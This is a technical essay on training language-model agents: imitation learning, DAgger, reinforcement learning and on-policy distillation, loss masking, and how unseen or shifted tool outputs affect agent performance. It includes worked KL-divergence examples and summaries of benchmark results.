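# Unseen tool outputs and the limits of on-policy training for AI agents

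## How an agent's context is built and how agents are trained

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files, run commands, query databases or open web pages, and chooses its next step after each result. Its context, meaning the text on which it conditions its next token, therefore includes both text the model wrote and text from outside, such as file contents and error messages. Developers can train a model on contexts that its own choices produce. This is called on-policy training, and they can do it only in environments they have built or collected. A deployed agent works in other environments, which may return text unlike anything in training. The agent could then become worse at its task and less likely to behave as its developers trained it to.

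### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that misreads dates. The agent opens a file, runs a test, gets an error and edits the code.

| What enters the context | Who wrote it | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with a description of the available tools | User and developer | x |
| A line of reasoning and a command that opens the file | Model | a₁ |
| The text of the file | Environment | o₁ |
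| A command that runs the test | Model | a₂ |
| An error report: the month must lie between 1 and 12 | Environment | o₂ |
| Reasoning that day and month have changed places, and an edit that swaps them | Model | a₃ |
| A notice that the edit succeeded | Environment | o₃ |

Each a is an action, which may contain reasoning as well as a tool call. Each o is an observation, which is any text or image that the environment puts into the context. A tool reply is an observation that one tool call returns. The history h is everything in the context before the model's next token, including the instructions, the model's text and all observations. The harness is the software between the model and the environment that runs the tool calls and formats the replies.

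The policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each possible action after a given history, and the environment E(o | h, a) gives the probability of each possible observation after that history and action. One turn of the loop then reads:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ), oₜ ~ E(· | hₜ, aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, uses nearly the same notation. E is a probability distribution because the same command can return different text at different times, for example after a colleague changes the file or a web page gets new content. The history reveals only part of the environment's underlying state. In the date example, the agent has seen one file in a project that may hold hundreds.

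Multiplying the turns together gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

P(τ) = p(x) · π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · E(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

A training update changes the π factors but not the E factors, which depend on the file system, the test runner or the website.

Real trajectories are much longer than the invented one. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding tasks can take up to 80 turns. In one trajectory from the paper, a small model spends its first 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and each turn adds a command and a reply to the history. A stronger model then takes over, finds the bug and fixes it.

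### Imitation and its compounding errors

The most direct way to train an agent is to have it copy recorded actions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect trajectories from a demonstrator, usually a stronger model, and often discard those that fail the task's tests. They then train a student model to raise the probability of each recorded action given the preceding history. If q is the demonstrator's policy and d(q) is the distribution of histories that arise when q acts, SFT minimises the average of −log π(a | h), with h drawn from d(q) and a from q(· | h).

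The student trains on histories that follow d(q), but once it acts alone, its own actions build the history, so the histories follow d(π) instead. Suppose the student starts by opening the wrong file, which the demonstrator never did. The history now contains a page of irrelevant code, and no recording shows how to continue from there. Machine learning researchers call this kind of mismatch between training inputs and later inputs covariate shift.

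*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the student can do than the demonstrator. Let ε be the probability that the student errs at a step, measured on the demonstrator's own histories, and let T be the number of steps. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the student's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because there is a chance of about ε that the first mistake occurs at any given one of the T steps, and after it every remaining step, up to T of them, may go wrong too.

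The bound is a worst case, though some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item but at test time has only its own previous prediction. With ε = 0.01 and T = 80, the formula they quote gives about 20 expected mistakes, compared with 0.8 if mistakes did not compound. Mistakes compound less in many agent tasks because the agent can recover from them, for example by opening another file after opening the wrong one.

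Lauffer and colleagues looked for the drift in coding agents. They ran two students and the demonstrator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten programming problems, 50 times each, and used a separate embedding model to convert the history at every turn into a vector. The distance between the students' vectors and the demonstrator's dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly, even though both students had trained on the demonstrator's recordings. Random subsets of the demonstrator's runs stayed close to each other throughout. The sample is small, and each distance is estimated from groups of ten vectors with 4,096 dimensions, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction. The vectors also combine the model's text with the environment's. But all the models worked on the same problems with the same tools, so the drift began with their choice of actions.

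### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), keeps the demonstrator involved throughout training. In the first round, the demonstrator usually acts alone, and the learner trains on the result. In each later round i, the demonstrator chooses each step with probability βᵢ, and the learner chooses it otherwise. The demonstrator also records the action it would have taken in every state visited, whoever was in control. The learner then retrains on these state-action pairs together with those from all earlier rounds. βᵢ falls towards zero over the rounds, so the new data increasingly come from states that the learner's own actions led to. At the end, the developers keep the policy that did best on validation.

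In the original tests, a learner steered a car in a racing game with a human as demonstrator, and played *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as demonstrator. Neither test involved a language model. Letting the demonstrator act only in the first round often worked best. In theory, the procedure reduces the growth of mistakes from T² to T, where T is the number of steps, under conditions that include a limit on how far a single mistake can set the demonstrator back.

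For a language agent, the "state" is the history. At every turn, Li and colleagues use the probability βᵢ to choose at random whether the student or the teacher acts. They record the teacher's preferred action whichever one acts, and train the student on those actions. They tested students on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 11.2% of the tasks before training, 22.9% after SFT and 27.3% after this version of DAgger. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8%, respectively.

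Lauffer and colleagues used a coarser scheme in which the student begins the task and the teacher takes over at a random turn and finishes it. The student then learns from the teacher's part of the trajectories that pass the tests. At the switch, the researchers rewrite the system message and earlier tool calls into the teacher's format, which shows how much of a history's wording comes from the harness. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 36.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 3,000 pure demonstrations, and 40.0% when about a third of a similarly sized set came from these mixed trajectories.

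### Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The student attempts a task, a checker returns a reward (say, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail), and the update raises the probability of actions from attempts that did better than expected and lowers that of actions from worse ones. All histories come from d(π). However, the feedback is thin, since a single number is used to assign credit or blame across as many as 80 turns. GRPO, a common variant, compares each attempt with others at the same task, so the student learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

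Li and colleagues included GRPO in their comparison and found almost no gain, with results of 11.6% for the smaller student and 8.2% for the larger. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because their GRPO runs used 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, while the other methods had a pool of 2,338.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own trajectories but replaces the single reward with a score for every token. The student generates text, and a teacher model computes the probability it assigns to each token given the text before it. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a form of imitation learning with an interactive expert, modelled on the DAgger family of algorithms. The tasks were summarisation, translation and arithmetic, where no environment inserts text between the student's tokens.

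A common objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's next-token distribution lies from the teacher's:

D(h) = Σᵥ π(v | h) · log [ π(v | h) / q(v | h) ]

Here v runs over all possible next tokens, q now stands for the teacher, and h includes any part of the current action the student has already written. Averaging D over histories from d(π) gives the loss. In a worked example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the loss heavily penalizes the tokens that begin a mistaken line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. The essay compares imitation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach, and reinforcement learning to playing without a coach. Fu, Huang and colleagues write that recent reports on the Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 models suggest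 a general move towards supervision on trajectories that the model itself generates.

Li and colleagues set the methods side by side by asking whose histories each one trains on. In outline:

| Method | Who acts while the history forms | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrator | The demonstrator's actions |
| DAgger | Demonstrator and student, shifting towards the student | The demonstrator's preferred action at each turn |
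| Reinforcement learning | Student | Its own actions, weighted by the outcome |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Its own tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities |

Long tasks remain difficult even when the training data is sampled from the student. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied on-policy distillation to ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With their smallest students, the divergence from the teacher rose during training while the success rate fell to nearly zero. The divergence also grew from turn to turn within a trajectory. The researchers attribute this to errors that accumulate until the student reaches histories so unfamiliar to the teacher that its probabilities no longer provide useful guidance.

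*TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in the same simulation, with the largest divergence between student and teacher in the early turns. It used a different pair of models, so both findings may hold. The paper's explanation is that a failing agent often falls into a loop, where student and teacher agree on the next token because the repetition makes it predictable. A small divergence late in a trajectory may therefore hide a large difference in judgement.

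The teacher's advice does not always help, either. In *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected the turns where student and teacher differed most, tried both actions from the same point, and let the student finish each time. The student could not always complete what the teacher's action had started. Averaged over two simulated environments, the teacher's action made a failing attempt succeed in 8.8% of cases and a successful one fail in 10.8%.

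### Loss masking

The training code stores a trajectory as one long string of tokens and has to mark which of them count towards the loss. It does so with a mask, a value mᵢ for each token i:

loss = Σᵢ mᵢ ℓᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, mᵢ is 1 for tokens that the model generated, and mᵢ is 0 for the rest. Zhang and colleagues spell this out for distillation: their mask covers generated tokens, "excluding prompts, observations, and padding". Lauffer and colleagues apply the same rule to the environment's text in SFT. In the date example, the two commands and the edit count towards the loss. The file, the error report and the notice of success do not.

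In reinforcement learning, the mask follows from the update, which uses the gradient of log P(τ) with respect to the model's parameters. The E factors do not depend on those parameters, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. In SFT, masking is a choice, and some researchers also train models to predict observations.

A masked token still influences learning. The model reads the error report before it writes the edit, and the gradient from the edit passes back through the model's internal representation of the report. Training therefore shapes how the model uses such text, but doesn't directly teach it to expect that report or to prepare for a different one.

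Developers can also mask some of the model's own tokens. Lauffer and colleagues exclude the student's opening turns from the loss and keep only the teacher's continuation. With this mask, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Without it, the student solved 31.8%, barely above its starting score of 31.2%. The 7-billion-parameter student's score did not change.

The student therefore learns how to respond to observations only from those that occurred in training. If training never returned a truncated log from a failed test, or a web page where a stranger had left instructions for agents, then no update depended on how the student handled one. The four methods in the table differ in who acts while the history forms, but all of them take their observations from the training environment, which may never return some of the text the student sees in deployment.

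## What on-policy sampling removes and what it leaves

Deployment trajectories can differ from training trajectories because the tasks differ, a different policy chose the actions, or the environment responds differently. The chain rule for KL divergence gives each cause its own term, and on-policy sampling removes only the term for the choice of actions. However, the size of a term is a poor guide to how much harm that difference causes.

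### The decomposition

Suppose a developer deploys a policy π on tasks from a distribution p′ in an environment E′. The training trajectories came from tasks p, an environment E and a policy b, which under SFT is the demonstrator. E and E′ include the harness, since it formats the replies. The two trajectory distributions are

P_train(τ) = p(x) · Πₜ b(aₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

P_dep(τ) = p′(x) · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · E′(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

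The KL divergence of deployment from training is the average of log(P_dep / P_train) over deployment trajectories. The logarithm turns the products into sums:

log(P_dep / P_train) = log(p′/p) + Σₜ log(π/b) + Σₜ log(E′/E)

At each step, one can average first over the next action or observation and then over everything before it. This gives

KL(P_dep ‖ P_train) = KL(p′ ‖ p) + Σₜ avg KL(π(· | hₜ) ‖ b(· | hₜ)) + Σₜ avg KL(E′(· | hₜ, aₜ) ‖ E(· | hₜ, aₜ))

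where "avg" is the average over the histories, and in the last sum also the actions, that occur in deployment. The three parts are the task term, the policy term and the environment term. Observation shift means that E′ differs from E. Setting b = π makes the policy term zero. The environment term does not contain b, so for a given deployed model no choice of b can change it.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves the same identity token by token for two language models. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) use it to compare agents that share an environment, so E cancels and only the policy term remains. They measured that term for eight models in ALFWorld by running each model and having all the others score its trajectories. When they estimated it from a single shared pool of recorded trajectories, the estimates ranked the 28 pairs of models almost correctly but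 were too high by a median factor of 7.5.

A developer can't measure the environment term this way, because a file system or website returns a reply without a probability, whereas a language model assigns one to every action. The developer would have to estimate the ratio E′/E from samples of both environments. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this for other kinds of data by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart and converting its output into a ratio.

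### A worked example

Take an agent that calls tool A or tool B at each step and gets either a normal reply or an error. The demonstrator picks A 90% of the time and the model 70%. Tools return errors in 1% of calls in training and 20% in deployment. The tasks stay the same, and none of these probabilities depends on the history. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the terms per step are

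policy: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154

environment: 0.2 ln(0.20/0.01) + 0.8 ln(0.80/0.99) = 0.429

The total over ten steps is 5.8 nats. If the developers replace the demonstrations with the model's own runs in the training environment, they remove 1.5 nats, about a quarter, and leave 4.3.

The policy term's share depends partly on the direction chosen for the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Averaging over training trajectories instead gives 0.116 nats per step for the policy term and 0.181 for the other term, which raises the policy term's share to 39%. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use the same additive split to trace a changed distribution to its causes. They prefer the direction this report uses, because after a change it is more natural to ask how likely the new data is under the old model than the reverse.

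### Why b never quite equals π

Even in on-policy training, b is usually a slightly different model from π. Agent runs vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave much of the hardware idle, so many systems keep generating trajectories while the weights change. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the system pauses unfinished runs at each weight update and resumes them under the new weights, so one trajectory can contain text from several versions of the policy. The trainer discards samples that lag too many versions behind. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) calls such a limit Stale-k, where Stale-1 means that the trainer accepts only trajectories at most one update old. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers instead recorded which policy version generated each token and dropped only the tokens that were too old from the gradient, so they could still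 train on the rest of a long run.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical probabilities either, because the software for generating text and the software for training use different numerical routines (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*). In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, a rounding difference can change the route and shift the probabilities sharply. The paper gives the example of a 4,096-token sequence with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, which by the chain rule adds up to at most 0.41 nats over the whole sequence. When the reward cannot exceed 1, a classical bound on the resulting error in the estimated improvement is 1,677. The paper's own bounds are far tighter but still above 1, so the theory does not settle whether such a mismatch does any harm.

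Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter student to answer questions with a search tool. When they sampled the student's trajectories only once, from the SFT checkpoint, average F1 (the overlap between given and correct answers) fell from 47.8 to 44.5 with one teacher and from 45.2 to 42.1 with another. When they sampled fresh trajectories throughout training, it rose to 49.6 and 48.4.

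Stale trajectories alone do not explain the fall. In the failed runs, the student had only the teacher's probability for the recorded token at each position. When the researchers also stored the teacher's probabilities for several alternative tokens at selected positions, trajectories from the same frozen model gave 50.5 and 49.5, slightly better than fresh ones. A moderate difference between b and π can therefore be harmless if the feedback is rich enough.

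### Why divergence is not harm

Suppose every tool reply begins with the current date and time. All the timestamps in deployment are later than those in training, so each had probability zero in training, and the KL divergence is infinite. Still, an agent that ignores timestamps behaves exactly as before. Zhang, Singh and colleagues make the general point that many shifts have no effect on a particular model or metric, and that some even improve performance.

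The harm depends on how the agent does after the replies that have become more common. Suppose a task needs one tool call, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time after a normal reply and 30% after an error. Raising the error rate from 1% to 20% costs

(0.20 − 0.01) × (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.124

or 12.4 percentage points of success. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time after an error, the same change costs only 2.9 points. The environment term is 0.429 nats in both cases.

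*A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) gives the general form. Let w(h) be a history's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training, and let ℓ(h) be the model's loss on that history. For a fixed model, the change in average loss from training to deployment equals the covariance of w and ℓ over the training histories. The average loss rises if the model does badly on the histories that became more frequent, and falls if it does well on them. The paper applies this result to a model's divergence from an expert, but it holds for any loss. In the example, w is 20 after an error and 0.81 after a normal reply, the failure rates are 70% and 5%, and the covariance is again 12.4 points.

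The identity holds only if every deployment history has non-zero probability in training. For a history with zero probability in training, w has no finite value, and the training data contain no direct measurement of ℓ.

### The model's own mistakes change what it observes

On-policy sampling does change which observations the agent meets, even though the environment's rules stay the same. The probability of an observation at a given history is

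P(o | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · E(o | h, a)

and so depends on the actions. Imagine a database that rejects every malformed query and also 1% of correct ones. A demonstrator who malforms 2% of queries gets an error about 3% of the time, and a student who malforms 15% gets one about 16% of the time. Training on the student's own runs would therefore supply about five times as many error messages. Something similar happens with empty search results, which follow from badly chosen search terms. Demonstrations contain fewer of both, especially if the developers discard failed runs. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) suggests that clean demonstrations of this kind teach a model to treat replies as confirmation even when they say otherwise.

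The student's mistakes cannot change how the training database answers a given query. Suppose the deployed database rejects correct queries during an outage, or cuts long results short without notice. If the training database never did either, no action by the student could have produced those replies during training. Practice with other errors may still help, since an outage message looks somewhat like a syntax error. It may also mislead the agent, because the right response to a syntax error is to rewrite the query, whereas the right response to an outage is to wait and try again. An agent that has learned only to rewrite would keep altering a correct query.

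After an unseen observation, the model has not been trained on what to generate next either, so its behaviour depends on how it generalises from other histories. The policy term does not reflect this dependence. It measures the divergence between b and π, so when b = π it is zero at every history, including those that training never reached.

The new text then stays in the context and influences later turns. After a strange reply, the model may misdiagnose what went wrong, issue a command that never occurred in training, and get another unfamiliar reply. The decomposition assigns all this divergence to the environment term, although the model wrote much of the unfamiliar text. The two sources of shift are therefore hard to separate in an actual trajectory, even though they are easy to separate in the formula.

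### What the guarantees assume about the environment

The theory behind DAgger has the same limit. Let J(π) be the policy's expected total cost over T steps, and J(π\*) the demonstrator's. Ross and colleagues show that after enough rounds of training, DAgger finds a policy with

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + u · T · ε + a constant

Here ε is the average loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the histories from all rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. With ε = 0.01 and 80 steps, the main term is 0.8 if u = 1 and 4 if u = 5. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, making the bound no better than the one for plain imitation. The proof also assumes a demonstrator who can label every state the learner visits, unlimited samples in each round, and a strongly convex loss.

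Ross and colleagues treat the environment as unknown but assume it is the same in training and use. Every quantity in their bound refers to states that the learner reaches in that environment. Moving the agent to a different environment changes the histories over which ε is averaged. It can also change u. For example, deleting the wrong file does little harm in a sandbox that restores it, but a great deal on a machine without a backup.

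A change of environment can bring back the quadratic growth in cost that DAgger avoids. Suppose we can pair the replies of E and E′ to the same history and action so that they differ with probability at most δ. The chance that a run has met a differing reply before step t is at most (t − 1)δ, so the total cost over T steps can change by up to δT(T − 1)/2. With δ = 0.01 and T = 80, that is 31.6 out of a maximum of 80. This is the worst case, in which a single changed reply ruins every later step. Li, Liu and colleagues use the same argument to compare two policies rather than two environments.

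Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, sort imitation problems into three regimes of covariate shift:

| Regime | Can the learner's type of model represent the demonstrator's policy? | Does the demonstrator visit every state the learner reaches? | What is enough for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Plain imitation with enough data |
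| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | Recorded demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | A demonstrator who answers queries during training |

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator. Plain imitation then performs worse than the demonstrator by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. The researchers reduce this gap to the order of Tε by using the simulator to find which states the learner visits and adjusting the training loss on the recorded demonstrations to match. They also argue that the standard benchmarks of the time belong to the easy regime, so good results for plain imitation on them are weak evidence of how it would perform on harder problems.

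All three regimes assume one fixed set of transition rules. A tool reply that never occurred in training resembles the hard regime, because it leads to a state that the demonstrator never visited. But querying the demonstrator helps only in states that the learner reaches while the demonstrator is available, and the learner will not reach this state in the training environment. The easy regime offers no protection either, because a learner that makes no errors on training states could still do anything after a reply that training never produced.

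### Unreliable teachers

Distillation has another problem that the decomposition leaves out. Even with b = π and E′ = E, the student may reach histories on which the teacher is unreliable, as *TCOD* hypothesizes.

In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is high when the teacher gives that text a low probability. Perplexity rose from turn to turn and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. They take this as a sign that the teacher becomes unreliable, though a competent teacher would also give a low probability to a foolish action.

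Guided-OPD mixes teacher and student turns, as DAgger does, and lowers the share of teacher turns from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training. Across three simulated environments, a student with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 15.0% success, compared with 11.3% under ordinary on-policy distillation. A 4-billion-parameter student reached 25.4%, up from 21.1%. The gradual reduction seems to matter. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 19.9% with it, but only 14.8% to 16.1% with a constant share of teacher turns, which was no better than using no teacher turns.

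*State-OPD* (2026) tests the teacher's judgement more directly by restoring ALFWorld to situations that students had reached and letting a 32-billion-parameter teacher take over. In one condition the teacher saw the full history, and in the other it saw the same actions and observations without the student's earlier reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter student, removing the reasoning raised the teacher's success by 0.8 points at early turns and by 20.3 points at late ones. The observations were the same in both conditions, so the student's reasoning must have misled the teacher.

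The same paper reran Guided-OPD with this larger teacher. Average success rose from 18.9% with ordinary distillation to 20.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, but fell from 26.1% to 25.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Hiding the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher and sampling more responses at uncertain points gave 20.8% and 31.7%, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

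*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the histories unchanged but gives less weight to turns where the teacher is unsure. It measures the teacher's confidence by the average probability of its most likely next token, and also has the teacher judge whether a turn needs correcting. This improved success on unseen ALFWorld tasks by up to 13.3% relative to standard distillation. Confidence is an imperfect guide, however, because the teacher can also be confident about the next token when the agent is stuck in one of the loops that *TurnOPD* describes.

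The problem also applies to unusual tool replies. Developers can add these to the training environment, but the student then learns to handle them only as well as the teacher does.

### The two-by-two test

To test whether on-policy training helps when tool replies change, researchers could train two agents from the same starting model on the same tasks, one by SFT and one on-policy. They would then test both agents with the training environment's replies and with altered ones. A small program between the tools and the model could alter the replies, for example by turning some normal ones into errors, while the task prompts stay the same.

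Two existing studies have similar designs. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents for machine learning development, takes agents trained with and without a set of diagnostic tools and tests each group both with and without the tools. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* compares SFT and reinforcement learning under altered tool feedback.

With the numbers from the one-call example, such a test might show that both agents succeed 95% of the time after a normal reply, but that after an error the SFT agent succeeds 30% of the time and the on-policy agent 80%. The on-policy agent may do better because it practised on errors that its own mistakes had caused.

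| | Errors in 1% of calls | Errors in 20% of calls | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.35% | 82.00% | 12.35 |
| On-policy | 94.85% | 92.00% | 2.85 |
| Difference in points | 0.50 | 10.00 | |

The two agents perform almost equally well with the training environment's replies, but they are 10 points apart once errors are common. If the effects of training method and environment were additive, both agents would lose the same amount. Their losses differ by 9.5 points, which is the interaction between method and environment. If the on-policy agent had lost more than the SFT agent, it might have been because it had adapted too closely to the replies it trained on.

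Because the training method and the environment interact, the share of the harm that comes from the environment depends on which is changed first. The best and worst cells differ by 12.85 points. Replacing on-policy training with SFT first lowers the score by 0.50 points, and then changing the replies lowers it by another 12.35, so the environment accounts for 96% of the total. Changing the replies first lowers the score by 2.85 points, and then replacing the method lowers it by another 10.00, so the environment accounts for 22%.

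Budhathoki and colleagues describe this dependence on order and propose the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over all possible orders. Here it assigns 7.6 points to the environment and 5.25 to the method. The rule treats both causes alike, but it is still a convention, and reporting all four cells gives more information. The interaction can also depend on whether changes are measured in points or as ratios. A fall from 80% to 40% is 20 points larger than a fall from 40% to 20%, but both halve the success rate.

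Zhang, Singh and colleagues avoid some of the testing by reweighting data from one environment to predict performance in another. This works only if everything that can occur in the new environment can also occur in the old one. If an error message never appeared in training, there is no data to reweight, so researchers have to run the agents on the altered replies.

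## Which observations count as unseen

Whether a tool output counts as unseen depends on how closely it must match one from training. If every character must match, almost every log file and web page that a deployed agent reads is unseen. If two error messages match whenever both report a failed call, few error messages are unseen.

An observation can be unseen without an observation shift. A coding agent that starts on an unfamiliar project reads files that never occurred in training, even if the file system, tools and harness work as before. The request led the agent to those files, so their novelty belongs to the task term, not the environment term.

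### Four senses

| Sense | Example | What training lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A known reply becomes more frequent | Timeouts rise from 1% to 20% of calls | Enough practice |
| A known message has a new format | Coordinates arrive as plain text instead of JSON, a notation for structured data | The layout |
| New content fills a known format | A lookup returns the phone number of a place outside the training database | The particular values |
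| A reply changes what the right action is | A tool reports that it is out of service and names another | The step from this reply to the right next call |

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) give examples of the last three. Their agents use twelve tools to look up places in Beijing. The database has random strings in place of the real names and phone numbers.

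In the paper's printed examples, the format test replaces a colon with the word "is" and removes some quotation marks. This is a milder change than the one the paper describes, from JSON to Markdown tables or raw logs. An agent that copes with the milder change might still fail on a long unstructured log.

The training and test databases have no places in common, so the agents read unfamiliar names and numbers even in the baseline, where the researchers alter nothing else. Any loss from altered replies therefore comes on top of whatever loss the new content causes.

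For the fourth sense, one altered reply rejects a call with mode 2 and specifies mode 3, and another directs the agent to a different tool. Sometimes the right action depends on the list of tools, which is part of the history, as well as on the text of the reply. In one test, a tool reports that it is unavailable but another tool can do the same job, so the agent should switch. In a second test, the message is nearly identical but no substitute exists, so the agent should admit that it cannot answer.

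The choice of how closely to compare can be written as a rule g that sorts observations into groups, for instance by exact wording or by type of message. Merging observations into groups can never increase the KL divergence:

KL(g(E′) ‖ g(E)) ≤ KL(E′ ‖ E)

where g(E) is the distribution over groups when E produces the replies. In the earlier example of rising error rates, sorting replies into normal ones and errors gives 0.429 nats per step. If the deployed tools also reword every reply, the right-hand side becomes infinite while the left-hand side stays at 0.429. The smaller figure is the relevant one only if the agent treats the reworded messages like the old ones, which developers have to test.

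### Requests, tools, replies and domains

Lv and colleagues call their setting OpenAgent and sort changes into four classes. A query shift alters the user's request, for example by burying it in small talk. An action shift alters the tools, through new names, new descriptions, merged functions or a reversed order of use. An observation shift alters the tools' replies. In a domain shift, everything changes together. For example, the agent looks up medical facilities instead of places on a map, but the steps that lead to an answer stay the same.

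Query shifts belong to the task term, as do new tool descriptions, which are part of the initial prompt x. But changing the tools usually changes the environment's replies too. For example, after the researchers renamed a tool, a call to its old name, which had worked in training, returned an error. A domain shift also affects both terms.

Other schemes have no class for tool outputs. *DIVE* (2026), which generates varied tasks for training tool use, distinguishes shifts in the task distribution, the pool of tools, the subset offered for a task, the calling protocol and the environment. A reworded error message would have to count as a shift in the environment, as would a move to software containers that keep their state between calls, so a drop in performance under that heading could come from either change.

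### Two meanings of "observation"

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "observation" in a different sense. The benchmark alters tool-use tasks in 22 ways and groups the alterations by the parts of a decision process. The "observation" group contains typos in the request and rewordings of the request, the tool descriptions and the parameter descriptions. Timeouts, refused access and malformed replies are in the "transition" group. The headline result that observation perturbations lower accuracy by less than 5 points therefore does not concern tool replies. The transition result does concern them, and shows an average loss of about 30 points.

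| Change | Class in Lv and colleagues' scheme | Class in *AgentRobustBench* | Term in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos or rewording in the request | Query | Observation | Task |
| Reworded tool description | Action | Observation | Task |
| Extra tool with the same or a similar name | Action | Action | Task |
| Misleading cost or speed in a tool's description | Action | Reward | Task |
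| Timeout, error code or malformed reply | Observation | Transition | Environment |
| New subject, with new tools and replies | Domain | None | Task and environment |

The label is inconsistent with the benchmark paper's own formal definition, which counts the outputs of executed tools as observations. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that shares two authors with the benchmark paper, has the same inconsistency. It lists "environment feedback" among an agent's observations but assigns the response to a tool call to the transition function. Its main example of an observation gap is a request in another language. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests were in Chinese instead of English, because models copied words from the request into parameters that had to be in English.

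The division comes from robotics, where it makes sense. A simulator can be wrong about how the world moves, such as the friction of a floor, or about what the sensors report. A language agent usually receives a single text that reflects both. Let s be the hidden state of the system before a call and s′ the state after it. Then

E(o | h, a) = Σ P(s | h) · T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | s′)

where the sum runs over s and s′, T describes what the call does, and O describes how the environment reports the result. A server outage changes T. A new log format changes O. A different database behind the same software changes P(s | h), the probability of each hidden state given what the agent has read. Each can change E, and any resulting difference in the replies is an observation shift.

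### Hard cases

A doubtful observation involves the environment term if, given the same history and action, the training environment would have returned it with a different probability than the deployment environment. It involves the policy term if the action that led to it was more or less likely in the training data than under the deployed model.

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for recovery from tool errors, sorts errors by who is at fault. The model is responsible for choosing the wrong tool, inventing one or filling in the wrong parameters, and the environment is responsible for timeouts and missing permissions. But an error can be the model's fault without reflecting a shift. If the model makes malformed calls as often in deployment as it did in on-policy training, and gets the same messages, neither term increases. If the model was instead trained with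 SFT on clean demonstrations, the same errors do reflect a policy term.

The environment term changes when the rules for a valid call change. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave the ALFWorld household simulation three tool interfaces. In the first, an agent moves with the call Go(receptacle="drawer 1"). In the second, it needs NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1"), and the old call returns "Invalid tool format". The prompt describes the new interface, so the task term changes too. If an agent trained on the first interface still uses the old call out of habit, it gets an unfamiliar error for a call that was correct in training.

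Error messages can also be worded differently in training and deployment. When Huang and colleagues could not run a faulty call on the real service and had no stored reply, they had GPT-4o write a reply. An agent trained on such replies would face an observation shift when it received the service's own messages.

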